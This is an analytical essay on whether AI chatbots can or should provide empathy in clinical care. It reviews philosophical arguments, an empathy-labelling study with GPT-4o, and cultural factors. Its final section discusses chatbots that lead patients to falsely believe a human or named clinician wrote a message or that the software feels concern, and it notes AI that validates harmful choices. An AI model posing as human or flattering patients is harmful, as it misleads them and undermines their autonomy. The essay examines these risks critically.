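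There is much less evidence about voice-based AI and about effects on patients' health. The review by Howcroft and colleagues found no study that compared a voice-enabled chatbot with clinicians, although telephone calls make up 26% of British general practice appointments. The closest substitute is a study of an AI avatar that talked to cancer patients about their treatment before they met their doctor. epocrates, a medical reference service, quotes the president of a European radiotherapy society as saying that the study suggests patients arrive better prepared and less anxious, but the researchers still plan to assess the avatar's effects on anxiety. The ASCO Post's *LLM-Based Preoperative Patient Communications Alleviate Anxiety, Physician Workload* reports a randomised trial in Shanghai in which AI-assisted communication before surgery reduced anxiety in men with prostate cancer. Reduced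 anxiety matters more to patients than a rating does, but the AI assisted the communication, so the trial does not show that software could manage it alone.

### Why medical empathy might need felt concern

High ratings will not persuade someone who thinks that a machine's empathy is an imitation, however good it is. Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021), in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI*, argue that empathic AI is "impossible, immoral, or both", and that better engineering can't change this. By empathy they mean imagining what a particular moment is like for a particular patient, guided by one's own emotions. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

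1. Patients benefit when they sense that a clinician is following their feelings in real time and is worried about them.
2. Clinicians can do this because they resonate emotionally with the patient, which draws their attention to what matters in that person's situation.
3. AI has no emotions with which to resonate and no motive to help. It can only infer what a patient needs by applying rules and data about other cases.
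4. AI therefore can't empathise, and can at best produce an imitation, which they call "empathy*".
5. Using the imitation in place of human empathy is wrong, because it misleads patients and lowers what people expect of human care.

The benefits claimed for a clinician's empathy are practical. Patients often hint at a worry before they disclose it, for example by saying anxiously that a headache kept coming back, and they say more if the doctor seems to notice. They are more likely to follow treatment if they trust the doctor, and trust depends partly on whether the doctor seems genuinely worried when there is reason to be. Cancer patients who felt that their doctor empathised with them when discussing the diagnosis coped better and looked more actively for treatment and support groups.

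Montemayor and colleagues draw on Ludwig Wittgenstein to explain why inference can't replace empathy. People do not work out that they are sad by noticing that their heads are hanging. So, they argue, empathy can't consist of observing someone's expression, recalling what one feels when making a similar expression, and inferring that the other person feels the same. The empathiser is moved first and then imagines the other person's situation. A system that can only make inferences would help patients by accident, because it has no aim of helping them. Montemayor and colleagues also compare such a system to psychopaths, who can be very good at reading emotions without feeling any concern.

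The claim about accident is the weakest part of the argument. A calculator has no motive to get sums right, yet its correct answers are not accidental. Developers likewise train chatbots to produce considerate replies far more often than chance would. The lack of a motive is more worrying in unusual cases. A concerned nurse who senses that something is wrong may keep asking questions after completing the checklist, while software will do so only if its training or instructions lead it to.

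Montemayor and colleagues say that empathising requires an emotional nature and attention directed at the other person, but no special inner sensation, so the argument does not depend on whether machines are conscious in that sense. A conscious computer would still fail to empathise if it lacked the social and emotional motivation behind that attention. But they also accept that the clinical benefits require patients to *feel* that someone empathises with them. If that feeling produces the benefits, a machine that reliably caused it might produce them too.

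The ratings show that readers can find a chatbot's text caring, so the lack of feeling behind it evidently isn't apparent in the words. The rating studies did not follow patients far enough to show whether they would disclose more to a chatbot, take their medicines or cope better with bad news. The ratings also don't count against the claim that imitating empathy is wrong, because if imitation misleads patients, a more convincing imitation will mislead more of them.

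Another objection is that this definition of empathy asks too much. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings*, a 2026 plan for a review, points out that requiring AI to feel is stricter than health care's usual standard, which is to understand the patient and communicate that understanding. AI could plausibly meet that usual standard, and it would be inconsistent for a medical school to treat feelings as optional for students but reject software for lacking them. Montemayor and colleagues could reply that schools never had to require an emotional nature because every student already had one. They also deny that AI has an intention to help, which is part of Hojat's cognitive definition of empathy.

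Montemayor and colleagues accept some uses of such software but object to calling them empathy. For example, a competent adult who knows that the replies are automated could use it as a kind of smart journal to reflect on their feelings. But health systems are under pressure to pay for fewer hours of human care, and calling the software's replies empathy could make the loss of that care look smaller than it is.

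### Whether empathy has to cost something

The psychologist Anat Perry makes a related case in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy* (2023). She argues that people can't feel that someone is sharing their pain or joy once they know that AI wrote the words. She also argues that because human empathy is tiring and limited, giving it to someone shows that they matter. AI's empathy takes no effort or time, so it can't show the recipient that they have "any unique importance".

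Tagesson and Stenseke (2024), in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, answer both arguments. They say the value of empathy does not depend only on the recipient's attitude, since a parent's empathy is valuable even if the child doubts it. Attitudes can also change. In one experiment, people who believed that an AI had caring motives saw it as more empathetic. As for the effort empathy takes, they cite research in which people who learned that empathy is unlimited became more empathic and more willing to hug someone from another social group. Tagesson and Stenseke doubt that the person hugged would think the hug less genuine. They also imagine personalised systems that would treat one user as more important than anyone else.

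Their example of the parent also counts against chatbots. If empathy can be valuable when the recipient doesn't feel it, then a patient could feel cared for without being cared for. The example of the hug misses Perry's point, because a hug still takes some of a person's time even if empathy is unlimited. A nurse who rings a patient on Friday morning can't ring somebody else then. A personalised system would imitate this sign of the patient's importance without anyone giving up the time that makes it informative. Perry's argument covers only part of medicine, though, since someone who wants a repeat prescription doesn't need proof of being uniquely important.

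Perry, Halpern, Montemayor and Fairweather later wrote a letter with six other researchers, *Does it matter if empathic AI has no empathy?* (Shteynberg et al., 2024). Blind ratings can't answer that question, because the raters don't know whether a person or a machine wrote each reply.

### The argument from recognition

Kreitmair (2025), in *The Fundamental Fallacy of "Empathic AI"*, starts from something she considers more basic than empathy. In the sense that she takes from the philosopher Hegel, to recognise someone is to treat them as a subject whose reasons count, rather than as an object. Her argument has these steps:

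1. Good clinical encounters involve trust, care, honesty and respect for the patient's autonomy.
2. These depend on the patient and clinician recognising each other, so patients are justified in expecting recognition.
3. Recognition has to be voluntary and mutual, and requires a capacity for consciousness.
4. Chatbots do not meet any of these conditions.
5. Most clinical encounters between patients and chatbots are therefore inadequate, even if they have good results.

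Kreitmair illustrates recognition with an invented patient, Mrs Miller, who has chest pains and has fainted twice. Mrs Miller wants to postpone a heart test because her family needs her. Her son has just had a baby, and she is flying to see them the next day. Her cardiologist takes this reason seriously, asking about the son and acknowledging how much this is to take on, but still advises against waiting.

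The voluntary condition requires that the doctor could have refused to take Mrs Miller seriously. If a person says "I recognize you as an equal" only because someone is dangling them off a skyscraper, those words are not recognition. Kreitmair thinks a chatbot has even less choice about its words than that person.

Kreitmair also argues that a being must be conscious to recognise someone. It must be able to take the person's perspective, which requires imagining their situation, and imagining is generally conscious. Some imagining may happen unconsciously, but she argues that only a being that has already imagined things consciously can imagine unconsciously.

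The mutual condition comes from Hegel's story of a lord and a bondsman. The lord treats the bondsman as a thing and so can't get meaningful recognition from him, because recognition has to come from someone he regards as free. A patient who wants recognition from a chatbot is in the lord's position. Kreitmair says that insults that would wrong a nurse don't wrong a chatbot.

Kreitmair's premise that chatbots are not conscious is contested. In a note, she acknowledges that some people think AI will become conscious or already is, but she calls this implausible and says that no chatbot now in use has the capacity for consciousness. Researchers have no agreed test for consciousness in machines. Her argument does not depend only on this premise, because a conscious chatbot would also need to be free to withhold recognition, and people would need to have obligations towards it. If those conditions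 were met, hospitals would have to ask whether they were treating the chatbot fairly, which would complicate any plan to use it as cheap labour.

Kreitmair's requirement that recognition be mutual causes more trouble, because some patients, such as people with severe dementia, may be unable to recognise anybody in her sense. She says that her argument does not settle whether empathic AI is acceptable for them. But a nurse can look after such a patient well or badly, so mutual recognition can't be what makes every clinical encounter good. Kreitmair mentions the philosopher Arto Laitinen's looser idea of "adequate regard", which a person can give to a being that can't return it, but she doubts that chatbots could provide even this. Although she could no longer use the argument about the lord and bondsman if she built her case on adequate regard, she could cover people with dementia, for whom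 care homes already use robots such as Paro, a mechanical seal.

The ratings do not test any of these premises. Even if a patient gave a chatbot full marks for empathy, that would not show that it was free or conscious, or that anybody owed it anything. Kreitmair also rules out an appeal to results. If a patient takes their medicine because a chatbot imitated recognition, she still considers the encounter inadequate. Her argument is therefore hard to refute with evidence. It is also hard to use when a clinic has to choose between services, because she does not say how much benefit a patient should give up for recognition.

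Kreitmair's argument also applies to some human care. If she is right, a clinician's approval of a sympathetic draft is not enough, and only the strong version of the principle would give patients what they are entitled to expect.

### The case for judging empathy by its effects

*In praise of empathic AI* (Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, 2024) examines how AI's expressions of empathy affect the people who receive them, and deliberately leaves aside whether AI can have empathy. People who feel understood and cared for may be better off even if they know the empathy is simulated, just as people can be moved by characters in a television drama they know are fictional.

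Inzlicht and colleagues compare AI with people as they are, who often avoid empathising because it is hard work. When they tried out ChatGPT, it did not tire, avoid strangers, favour one social group over another or bend rules of fairness for the person it was comforting. They ran these trials themselves, with prompts based on psychology experiments, so the results are weak evidence of how a medical chatbot would treat thousands of different patients. They also cite studies in which people were more willing to disclose personal matters to a virtual agent, because they worried less about being judged, and felt as good after confiding in a chatbot as after confiding in a person.

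Inzlicht and colleagues also list serious risks. People who get used to unlimited empathy may come to find friends and doctors cold. Those who let AI express concern on their behalf may get worse at doing it themselves. A system that validates everything may encourage harmful behaviour. For example, a patient who wants to stop taking insulin because of weight gain needs someone to understand why and also to disagree. Inzlicht and colleagues insist that users should know when they are dealing with AI, and call for research into designing such systems well. They make a good case for not dismissing machine-made comfort, but they do not argue that it should replace clinicians.

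### Patients who would rather tell a machine

Some patients want a chatbot precisely because no person is there. One participant in *Cautious optimism*, a study of public views on medical AI, did not want to tell a human doctor certain things "for risk of being judged". If patients prefer the machine, it seems presumptuous to call their encounters with it inadequate.

Kreitmair accepts this for encounters that everyone agrees are transactional, such as booking an appointment. She considers extending the exception to any patient who doesn't expect recognition, but decides against it because she thinks most clinical encounters need recognition whether or not the patient wants it. Her example is counselling, where part of the value is that the counsellor accepts the patient. Acceptance means something only from a person who could have disapproved, and a chatbot can't disapprove, so it can't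 accept anyone. She says that believing a chatbot could replace a person in every clinical encounter is what Jean-Paul Sartre called "bad faith", a form of self-deception.

This is a good explanation of what a counselling chatbot lacks, but it doesn't fit every patient who fears judgement. A man who has never told a doctor how much he drinks may just want to get the number into his record without watching anyone's face, and may not be looking for acceptance. If he tells a chatbot, his doctor gets a fuller history. Montemayor and colleagues attribute that benefit to emotional attunement, but here no attunement was needed. He will still need a person to discuss the drinking with him, and he may care about acceptance then.

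Other evidence on preference favours people. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), participants consistently chose a human over AI when they wanted emotional engagement. Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* reports that they were willing to wait days or weeks for a person's reply when a chatbot's was available immediately. Wagner's *Why care resists coding* (2026) cites an experiment that randomly assigned patients to consider care from a person, from AI with a physician's oversight, or from AI alone. Those in the AI-only group reported less trust and satisfaction than those in the other two groups.

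These choices are compatible with the blind ratings, because someone may like a chatbot's wording and still want to hear from a person. They also limit what the objection from preference supports. If some patients prefer a chatbot, that is a reason for a clinic to offer them one, but not to withdraw clinicians from everybody else.

### Patients who would otherwise have nobody

Kreitmair thinks most patients who talk to a chatbot instead of a clinician do so because clinicians are unavailable or too expensive. One company offers AI "nurses" for under nine dollars an hour, including one called Linda for patients with heart failure. A chatbot may be better than a rushed conversation with a clinician or no conversation at all, and this is a more serious objection to her argument than patients' preference for chatbots.

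Kreitmair replies that a shortage of staff does not force health systems to provide inadequate encounters, and that there may be other solutions, perhaps some that use AI. She does not say what they are, because staffing is outside the scope of her article. *AI is beating doctors at empathy*, an essay from the University of Leicester, where four of Howcroft's co-authors work, describes AI's apparent advantage in empathy as "a symptom, not the disease." It calls for less administrative work, longer consultations and changes to the conditions that burn clinicians out.

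That is a fair answer to a hospital that could hire more nurses but would rather not, though it does little for a patient who can't see a nurse this year. Without the chatbot, she may get no reply, or the kind of purely practical reply that most Geisinger patients received when they expressed distress. Kreitmair's standard separates adequate encounters from inadequate ones but doesn't rank the latter, and an inadequate encounter can be far better than none.

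She does leave room for a compromise in which a chatbot answers factual medical questions without a human name or face and without imitating personal interest, as long as it supplements clinicians. This would give patients much of the information they lack, but it might comfort them less. We can't tell how much less from the rating studies, because they compared chatbots with clinicians rather than warm chatbots with plain ones.

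The main danger of accepting chatbots as a stopgap is that they make the staff shortage easier to tolerate. A health system that fills a gap with software has less reason to hire staff, and patients may gradually stop expecting to talk to a person. Montemayor and colleagues' warning about lowered expectations is most plausible in this case, but it is a prediction, and they present no evidence that expectations have fallen. A health system could test it by tracking waiting times and nursing posts after introducing a chatbot.

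### Whether empathy can be outsourced

The paediatrician and bioethicist John Lantos has taken both sides of this question. In *Outsourcing empathy*, he discusses a trial by Sharma and colleagues in which people replying to posts on a peer-support website wrote more empathic replies when they received feedback from an AI coach. Lantos suggests that doctors could hand over many tasks, including empathy, to "a machine that will do it better and for less money." He thinks it is hard to say what only doctors should do, because nobody has agreed on what we want from them. But the trial is evidence for the more modest aim of augmentation, since people wrote the replies and decided what to do with the coach's suggestions.

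Lantos's later essay, *Empathy in the Age of AI*, is much more sceptical. He distinguishes between understanding a patient, sharing their feelings, communicating this to them, and what he calls moral empathy, which means letting the patient's own view of their suffering change how one responds. He argues that most tests of AI measure only the communication. The writer Leslie Jamison noticed the same problem when she worked as an actor in medical students' examinations. The marking scheme rewarded shallow phrases that, as a patient, she found worse than nothing. An LLM can score well on such a scheme because it has learned the phrases.

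This distinction explains how the ratings can be accurate even if the critics are right, and it suggests that software can take over some of the wording. But communication can't always be separated from the rest of care. For example, "I understand why you want to wait" should come from someone who has considered whether waiting is safe.

Wagner's argument for keeping a clinician involved doesn't depend on a theory of consciousness. Wagner defines care as including responding to a patient's needs as they change, treating the patient as a particular person, and being answerable for how one has interpreted and met those needs. A chatbot can't be answerable in this way, however comforting its replies are. Suppose a patient goes home after surgery and gets automated messages asking about pain and fever. She answers "fine, I suppose", and the system reassures her. If she was not fine, no person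 misread her answer, so no one can be asked why her hesitation went unnoticed.

A hospital could accept legal liability for the system, as it does for a faulty drip, and compensate the patient if she came to harm. Wagner also wants a person who can reconsider how they understood her and respond differently next time. A named nurse who reads the patient's answers, and whom the patient can reach, could take responsibility for the follow-up even if software wrote all the questions.

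## Judging when a patient needs empathy

A nurse who takes responsibility for a reply first has to decide whether the patient's message calls for empathy at all. A reply can offer comfort that the patient doesn't want, or offer it at the wrong moment. Studies of clinicians' messages mostly count missed opportunities for empathy, so readers can easily assume that more empathy is always better.

### When empathy is misplaced

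Someone who asks how many paracetamol tablets they can take in a day wants a number. If the reply begins with sympathy, the patient has to read past it to find the number, and may wonder what the clinic thinks is wrong. Most of the people interviewed for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) found a chatbot's empathy unnecessary or even disruptive when they wanted information or had a task to finish. Their examples included research and office work, so a worried patient may feel differently. *SENSE-7* (2025), a study of longer conversations with AI, also found that people don't want empathy in every situation, and recommends letting them choose how much they get or turn it off.

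Empathy can also alarm patients. According to research cited in *How are emotional distress and reassurance expressed in medical consultations*, responses that give patients room to talk about their feelings build rapport, but may lead them to expect something unpleasant. A sentence of sympathy above a normal test result could easily have that effect.

Reassurance doesn't always work, either. In *Reassurance and the anxious cancer patient*, patients whose doctors reassured them by describing a plan tended to become more anxious over the following week. Doctors may have offered more plans to the patients with most to fear, so this doesn't show that the reassurance did harm. *Doctor, please tell me it's nothing serious* suggests why reassurance might fail. Patients had specific worries, and what reassured them seemed to depend on the worry. For example, someone who fears that their headaches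 are caused by a brain tumour will get little comfort from hearing that headaches are unpleasant.

The timing of empathy also matters. Amelung, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *How sensitive do we want AI to be?*, had two experts assess 12 long conversations in which volunteers acted out medical scenarios with chatbots. The chatbots said they were "sorry to hear" about the first complaint, but not when they later gave the user alarming information. One told a user with abdominal pain that the symptoms would probably pass, then called the vomiting a cause for concern without acknowledging that it had changed its assessment. When the user asked whether they needed to be seen that day, it replied that it couldn't find any relevant information. A count of sympathetic phrases would have missed this failure, although 12 conversations with models that are now old provide little evidence about current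 chatbots.

For these reasons, *MATE* (2025) treats empathy as something to fit to the person and the situation rather than a single quantity to turn up or down. A reply can be suitably gentle in tone and still agree with something that should have been questioned.

### How the Empathy Applicability Framework works

Randhawa and colleagues designed the Empathy Applicability Framework to make this judgement before anyone writes a reply. Earlier software mostly scored the empathy in existing replies or assumed that every message needed some. The team read 300 patients' questions to two online medical services, HealthCareMagic and iCliniq, and sorted the cues that a patient did or didn't need empathy. They then matched these cues to an established account of what good communication with patients should do.

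The framework covers two kinds of response. An emotional reaction expresses warmth or concern, as in "I'm sorry, that sounds frightening." An interpretation shows that the doctor understands the patient's feelings or circumstances, as in "You've followed the instructions for a month and nothing has changed, so I can see why you're losing patience." The two correspond roughly to affective and cognitive empathy. Each either applies to a message or does not, and if neither applies, the reply should keep to the facts.

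| | Cues that it applies | Cues that it does not apply |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reaction | The patient states a strong negative emotion, or implies one; the symptoms suggest a life-threatening or chronic condition; the patient is asking about a child, partner or other close relation | A purely factual question; routine health management; a neutral description of symptoms; a hypothetical question |
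| Interpretation | The patient states or implies feelings; describes circumstances that affect how they feel; has symptoms that disrupt daily life or wear them down; or is distressed by uncertainty about their health or treatment | The same four kinds of message, as long as they contain no distressing circumstances or uncertainty |

The team labelled some examples by hand. In one, a parent writes that their son has had frequent headaches for a week and that over-the-counter medicines haven't helped. The parent doesn't mention emotion, but the team says an emotional reaction applies because a parent in that position is probably worried. In another, a patient has taken a medicine as prescribed without improvement and asks, "Is there something I'm doing wrong?" An interpretation applies because the question implies frustration and possibly self-blame. A patient whose tonsil pain has cleared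 up after antibiotics, but who still feels something stuck in the throat, doesn't need an emotional reaction. The suggested reply explains that the sensation is common and says when to see the specialist again.

These decisions seem sensible, but other examples are harder to defend. When someone whose ankle has swollen after a long walk asks, "Should I be concerned?", the framework treats the question as neutral. But it lists "I am wondering if I should see a doctor" as an expression of distressing uncertainty. It is hard to see more distress in that sentence than in the ankle question.

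### How well people and software agreed

To test the framework, the team had two people and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, label 1,296 questions from the same two services. The two annotators were a man with a computer science degree and a woman with a master's in linguistics, both from Pakistan and fluent in English. The team chose people without clinical training because patients' ratings of a doctor's empathy often differ from the doctor's own, and because clinicians tend to concentrate on the diagnosis and overlook emotion. The annotators practised on 200 other questions, discussing their differences after each round, and then worked independently. GPT-4o labelled every question five times, and the team used the majority label.

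The two people agreed about emotional reactions on 981 of the 1,296 questions, or 75.7%. That sounds high, but two people choosing between two labels will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the agreement beyond chance with the most that was possible:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The man thought 585 questions (45.1%) needed an emotional reaction, and the woman 746 (57.6%). If each had labelled questions at random in those proportions, both would have said yes to 0.451 × 0.576, or 26.0% of questions, and no to 0.549 × 0.424, or 23.3%, so they would have agreed on about 49.3% by chance. They actually agreed on 75.7%. Kappa is therefore (0.757 − 0.493) ÷ (1 − 0.493), or 0.521, which means they achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. They agreed less on interpretations, giving the same label to 898 questions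 (69.3%), with a kappa of 0.404.

Such scores are normal for judgements about empathy, even among specialists. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, had three communication experts rate 200 supportive conversations using four schemes. Average agreement ranged from 0.41 to 0.60 depending on the scheme, on a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. The experts agreed well about whether a reply asked about the other person's experiences (0.76) but poorly about whether it communicated an understanding of those experiences (0.29). The two annotators in Pakistan were therefore probably not unusual in having trouble with interpretations.

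Across all 1,296 questions, GPT-4o's kappa with either person was between 0.36 and 0.53. Randhawa and colleagues calculated higher figures, 0.614 for emotional reactions and 0.659 for interpretations, using only the 820 questions where the two people had given the same labels on both dimensions. These figures make GPT-4o appear to agree with the people better than they agreed with each other, but they exclude the 476 hardest questions, more than a third of the total.

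The published counts also show that GPT-4o did worse outside the easy questions. When two people disagree about a yes-or-no label, GPT-4o must match exactly one of them, so the counts can be used to calculate how often it matched them when they agreed. On 161 questions, the two people agreed about emotional reactions but not about interpretations. GPT-4o matched their shared view of emotional reactions on 65% of these, compared with 81% of the 820 easy questions.

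The team also trained smaller language models to predict the labels. The best achieved a macro-F1 score of 0.92 for emotional reactions and 0.87 for interpretations. An F1 score reflects both how often the model was right when it used a label and how many of the messages that deserved the label it found. Macro-F1 is the average of the scores for "applicable" and "not applicable", and a perfect score is 1. A much simpler method that looks only at which words and short phrases appear scored 0.84 and 0.80, so patients' wording alone predicts the labels fairly well. OpenAI's o1, which received a definition of each dimension but none of the cues, scored 0.40 and 0.53, while random guessing scored 0.47 and 0.43. A general notion of empathy was evidently not enough to reproduce these annotators' decisions.

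Kumar and colleagues warn that F1 scores can hide weak agreement when one label is much more common than the other. The two labels were almost equally common in the test questions, so that isn't a serious concern here. The bigger problem is that the team trained and tested these models only on questions where the two people agreed. A clinic would also receive messages that people disagree about, and no one knows how the models would do on those.

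### Where the labels diverged

Much of the disagreement was about distress that a patient had implied without stating. The first author reread 50 such cases and found that more than half could reasonably be read either as signs of distress or as requests for facts. When a patient asked about pain and her menstrual cycle, the female annotator saw distressing uncertainty and the male annotator saw a request for a diagnosis. With only one man and one woman, there is no way to tell whether gender explains the difference. When judging emotional reactions, he classed 412 questions as purely factual and she classed 38 that way, although both had trained on the same guidelines.

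GPT-4o and the human annotators had slightly different guidelines. The annotators' examples of distressing uncertainty included "Should my wife also get examined?", while GPT-4o's began with "I feel lost." GPT-4o could also give several reasons for a label, while the annotators mostly gave one. These details may explain some of the differences between GPT-4o and the annotators.

GPT-4o also cited serious symptoms as grounds for an emotional reaction in 100 questions where neither annotator thought one was needed. Randhawa and colleagues examined 25 of these. In 40% of them, GPT-4o was right and the annotators had failed to recognise a chronic or life-threatening condition, such as complications after a liver transplant. Another 16% were debatable, including a mild fever that had persisted after kidney stones. In the remaining 44%, vivid descriptions had led GPT-4o to overestimate the severity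 of minor problems, such as a numb lip after dental trouble. Because the sample was small, the true share of cases where GPT-4o was right could be anywhere from about a quarter to three-fifths.

GPT-4o was least reliable at recognizing hardship, meaning symptoms that wear a patient down or circumstances that make an illness harder to bear. The team reviewed 45 cases in which GPT-4o and people disagreed about hardship. In 20–25% of these cases, GPT-4o had noticed real distress that the people missed, but in 75–80% it had mistaken physical discomfort for emotional distress.

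GPT-4o recommended sympathy much more often than either person. The published kappas imply that it marked an emotional reaction as applicable to about 73% of the questions, compared with 45% for the man and 58% for the woman.

### Culture and the need for empathy

Randhawa and colleagues suspect that culture explains some of this. GPT-4o was trained mostly on Western text, and it often classified minor inconveniences as needing empathy when their South Asian annotators did not. This is plausible, but the study had no Western annotators for comparison. If two Americans had also found GPT-4o too sympathetic, the explanation would have to be something else, such as training that rewards a caring tone.

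Research on depression suggests that treating bodily complaints as distress is not always a Western mistake. *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?* (Sakai, An and colleagues, 2025) reviews clinical studies in which East Asian patients with depression more often reported physical symptoms, such as tiredness or pain, and Western patients more often reported sadness. In one study, 60% of Malaysian Chinese patients came with physical symptoms, compared with 13% of white Australians. The usual explanation is that a physical complaint lets people seek help without the stigma of mental illness. If such a patient reports an aching back, software that detects distress may be right even when a human annotator labels the complaint as purely physical.

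That doesn't mean GPT-4o had a sound basis for what it did. Sakai and colleagues asked five language models to choose the symptoms that a depressed person from each of six countries would have. When they wrote the prompts in English, only 3 of the 30 combinations of model and prompt design reproduced the clinical pattern. Prompts in Japanese, Chinese and Hindi moved the results closer to that pattern in half the combinations, but moved GPT-4o's results further from it.

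Even when a patient plainly needs empathy, cultures differ over how to show it. *Rethinking empathy development in childhood and adolescence* describes a Western preference for talking openly about feelings. In many Asian, African and Middle Eastern settings, people more often show empathy by respecting elders, attending to others' needs and fulfilling their role towards them. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) points out that unwritten rules about when and how to show emotion also vary between cultures. Software can therefore identify distress correctly and still produce a response that embarrasses the patient. *Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution* (2026) notes that researchers have paid little attention to what happens when a text's writer and reader follow different cultural norms, which must happen constantly in a city hospital.

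Eichbaum and Bleakley (2025), in *Re-visioning intercultural relational empathy*, think clinicians need to do more than choose the right style of empathy. They warn that a clinician's personal expression of empathy can be intrusive across cultures, and they want clinicians to hold back at first and work out with the patient what good care would be. In one of their examples, an elderly Romanian man in a British hospital was about to have a catheter inserted through his groin. His translator, a young woman, had no direct equivalent for "groin", and the nearest phrase, "between the legs", confused him. A program that scanned his words for emotion would not have helped, because he needed an explanation he could understand.

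Communication failures contribute to about one in ten patient safety incidents, and patients from linguistic minorities suffer more harm than others. In *Augmenting Human Empathy*, Howick proposes a "Cultural AI Empathy Assistant" that would learn from data collected in particular regions and show clinicians how people there tend to express distress. It might alert them that a patient who barely complains could be in serious pain, or that more expressive language may be customary and not a sign of severity. The clinician would still decide what to do. Patients and practitioners from different backgrounds would oversee the project, and communities could withdraw their consent if the software misrepresented them. Howick also plans a database of AI-related harms, and has a network of 12 centres in nine countries through which to test the assistant.

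This plan has no results yet. Its main danger is that a generalisation about a group may not be true of a particular patient. Someone who says little about pain may not have much. The opposite mistake is worse, because a nurse who has learned that people from a certain region complain loudly may discount a complaint she ought to act on. A prompt such as "ask this patient to rate the pain" would be less risky than an explanation of what the patient's manner means.

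Software like GPT-4o seems most likely to overlook the reserved patients who concern Howick. In the study by Randhawa and colleagues, all three labellers marked the shortest questions as needing empathy much less often than the longest. Longer messages contain more evidence of distress, but someone who mentions severe pain in eight words gives the software very little to detect.

### What a label can settle

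A model's label can settle the easy cases, but clinicians hardly need help with those. When two trained people disagree about whether the writer of a message is upset, the text alone may not contain the answer. A model can still label such a message "not applicable", but that is only one defensible reading. This ambiguity is a better reason for clinicians to keep the final say than any belief that they are good at reading messages.

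Clinicians may not be especially good at judging when a patient needs empathy. Kumar and colleagues compared how experts and untrained raters scored replies to people seeking support with how those people scored the replies themselves. The untrained raters agreed with the recipients more closely than the experts did (median kappa 0.33 against 0.11), though perhaps only because untrained raters and recipients both scored generously. Clinicians, however, can find out more by looking at the record, remembering how the patient usually writes, or asking the patient.

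Randhawa and colleagues adapted their framework's two dimensions from an older scheme, EPITOME, but left out its third, explorations, which covers replies that ask about a person's feelings and experiences. They left it out because they think a doctor must first decide whether a message needs empathy. In the disputed cases, though, a question may be the best way to decide. Asking "Is there anything about the result that particularly worries you?" does little harm to a patient who only wanted the facts, and it avoids presuming a feeling that may not be there. But it requires another exchange of messages, which matters if the patient is frightened or the inbox is full.

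The serious cases that GPT-4o caught are a strong reason to have the software. Two attentive annotators with weeks to do the work read about complications after a liver transplant and saw no need for an emotional reaction. A doctor would probably have done better, and the study didn't compare GPT-4o with doctors, so GPT-4o's advantage might shrink in a clinic. But doctors don't answer every message, and some of the clerical staff who share Geisinger's office accounts may know little more about transplants than the annotators did. If the software flagged the symptoms as possibly serious, these staff might call the doctor as well as reply more kindly.

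Staff will learn very little from a flag if software flags three messages in four, as GPT-4o did for emotional reactions. It would help if the flag named the cue, such as "fever after a transplant", because "possible distress" gives a nurse nothing to check. Randhawa and colleagues suggest replacing the yes-or-no label with grades of need, and building models that preserve differences between annotators. A nurse could then see when readers would probably disagree about a message, and ask about it.

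The absence of a flag is harder to handle. An unnecessary flag takes up a few seconds of the nurse's time, and she can see that it was unnecessary. But if the software misses a patient's distress, nothing appears on the screen to make her look again.

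## Deception: what patients are led to believe

Patients who receive comforting words will form a view about who wrote them. Suppose a patient writes to her doctor after a bad week and the reply begins, "I'm so sorry, that sounds exhausting." She will probably assume that the doctor wrote the sentence and felt sorry. If software drafted it and the doctor sent it with barely a glance, she is wrong on both points. But perhaps nobody meant to mislead her, which makes it hard to say whether anyone has deceived her.

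### Three beliefs that can be false

Patients may falsely believe that a human being wrote an automated message of empathy, that the clinician named on it wrote it, or that the speaker feels the concern it expresses. A patient can hold one of these false beliefs without the others. If a nurse answers in a doctor's name, the patient is right that a human being wrote the message but wrong about who it was. A patient can also know that she is talking to a program, yet believe that it has grown fond of her.

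| False belief | How a patient might come to hold it | Effect of a notice that AI wrote the message |
|---|---|---|
| A human being wrote the words | A clinic's chatbot introduces itself as "Sam from the care team" | Corrects the belief, if the patient sees the notice |
| The named clinician wrote them | A doctor sends an AI draft under her own name | Corrects the belief, but leaves open whether the doctor read the draft |
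| The speaker feels what it says | A program tells a patient that it is relieved or worried | May leave the belief as it was |

Telling patients that a chatbot is an AI does least to counter the belief that it has feelings. A post from the Uehiro Oxford Institute describes a study in which 67% of participants attributed some degree of conscious experience to ChatGPT. In a separate survey, reading ChatGPT transcripts made people more inclined to see human qualities in the model, even though researchers had told them that an LLM wrote the transcripts. Someone could attribute some degree of consciousness to a chatbot without thinking that it worries about them, but a clinic still can't count on the word "AI" to remove the impression that a chatbot has feelings. Rahsepar Meadi, Sillekens and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care*, also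 report a concern that some patients will go on believing that a person or a malevolent force is behind a chatbot after learning that it is a machine.

### Whether deception needs an intention

In the strict sense, deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to believe something false. A language model probably doesn't intend anything, so anyone who uses this definition has to look for the intention in the company that built it or the clinic that installed it. Sometimes the intention is easy to find, as in designs that exploit people's tendency to see human qualities in machines, which Vian Bakir and Andrew McStay call "dishonest anthropomorphism". Often there is no such intention. A hospital that buys a drafting tool to clear its inbox leaves uncorrected what patients already believe about who writes the replies, but it isn't trying to make them believe it.

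In *Chatbots Are Not People* (2023), the consumer group Public Citizen defines a system as deceptive if it can systematically induce false beliefs, whether or not it has goals of its own. This definition covers the hospital, but it also covers much else. Some patients surely mistake an automatic appointment reminder for a personal text, and it would be odd to accuse the clinic of deceiving them.

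The ethicist Beatrice Marchegiani argues that the central problem is "anthropomorphic false beliefs" and their effect on people's autonomy. She prefers to set aside the word "deception". Whether these beliefs also amount to deception depends on an intention that may not exist. Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues (2026) include her position among the 22 works they examined in their *Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents*.

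This approach is more practical for a clinic, which can ask its patients what they believe but has no good way to determine what a software company intended. Intention still matters for blame. A company that gives its chatbot a nurse's name so that patients will obey it deserves more criticism than one that never thought about the matter, but the patients of both companies are equally badly placed to make decisions.

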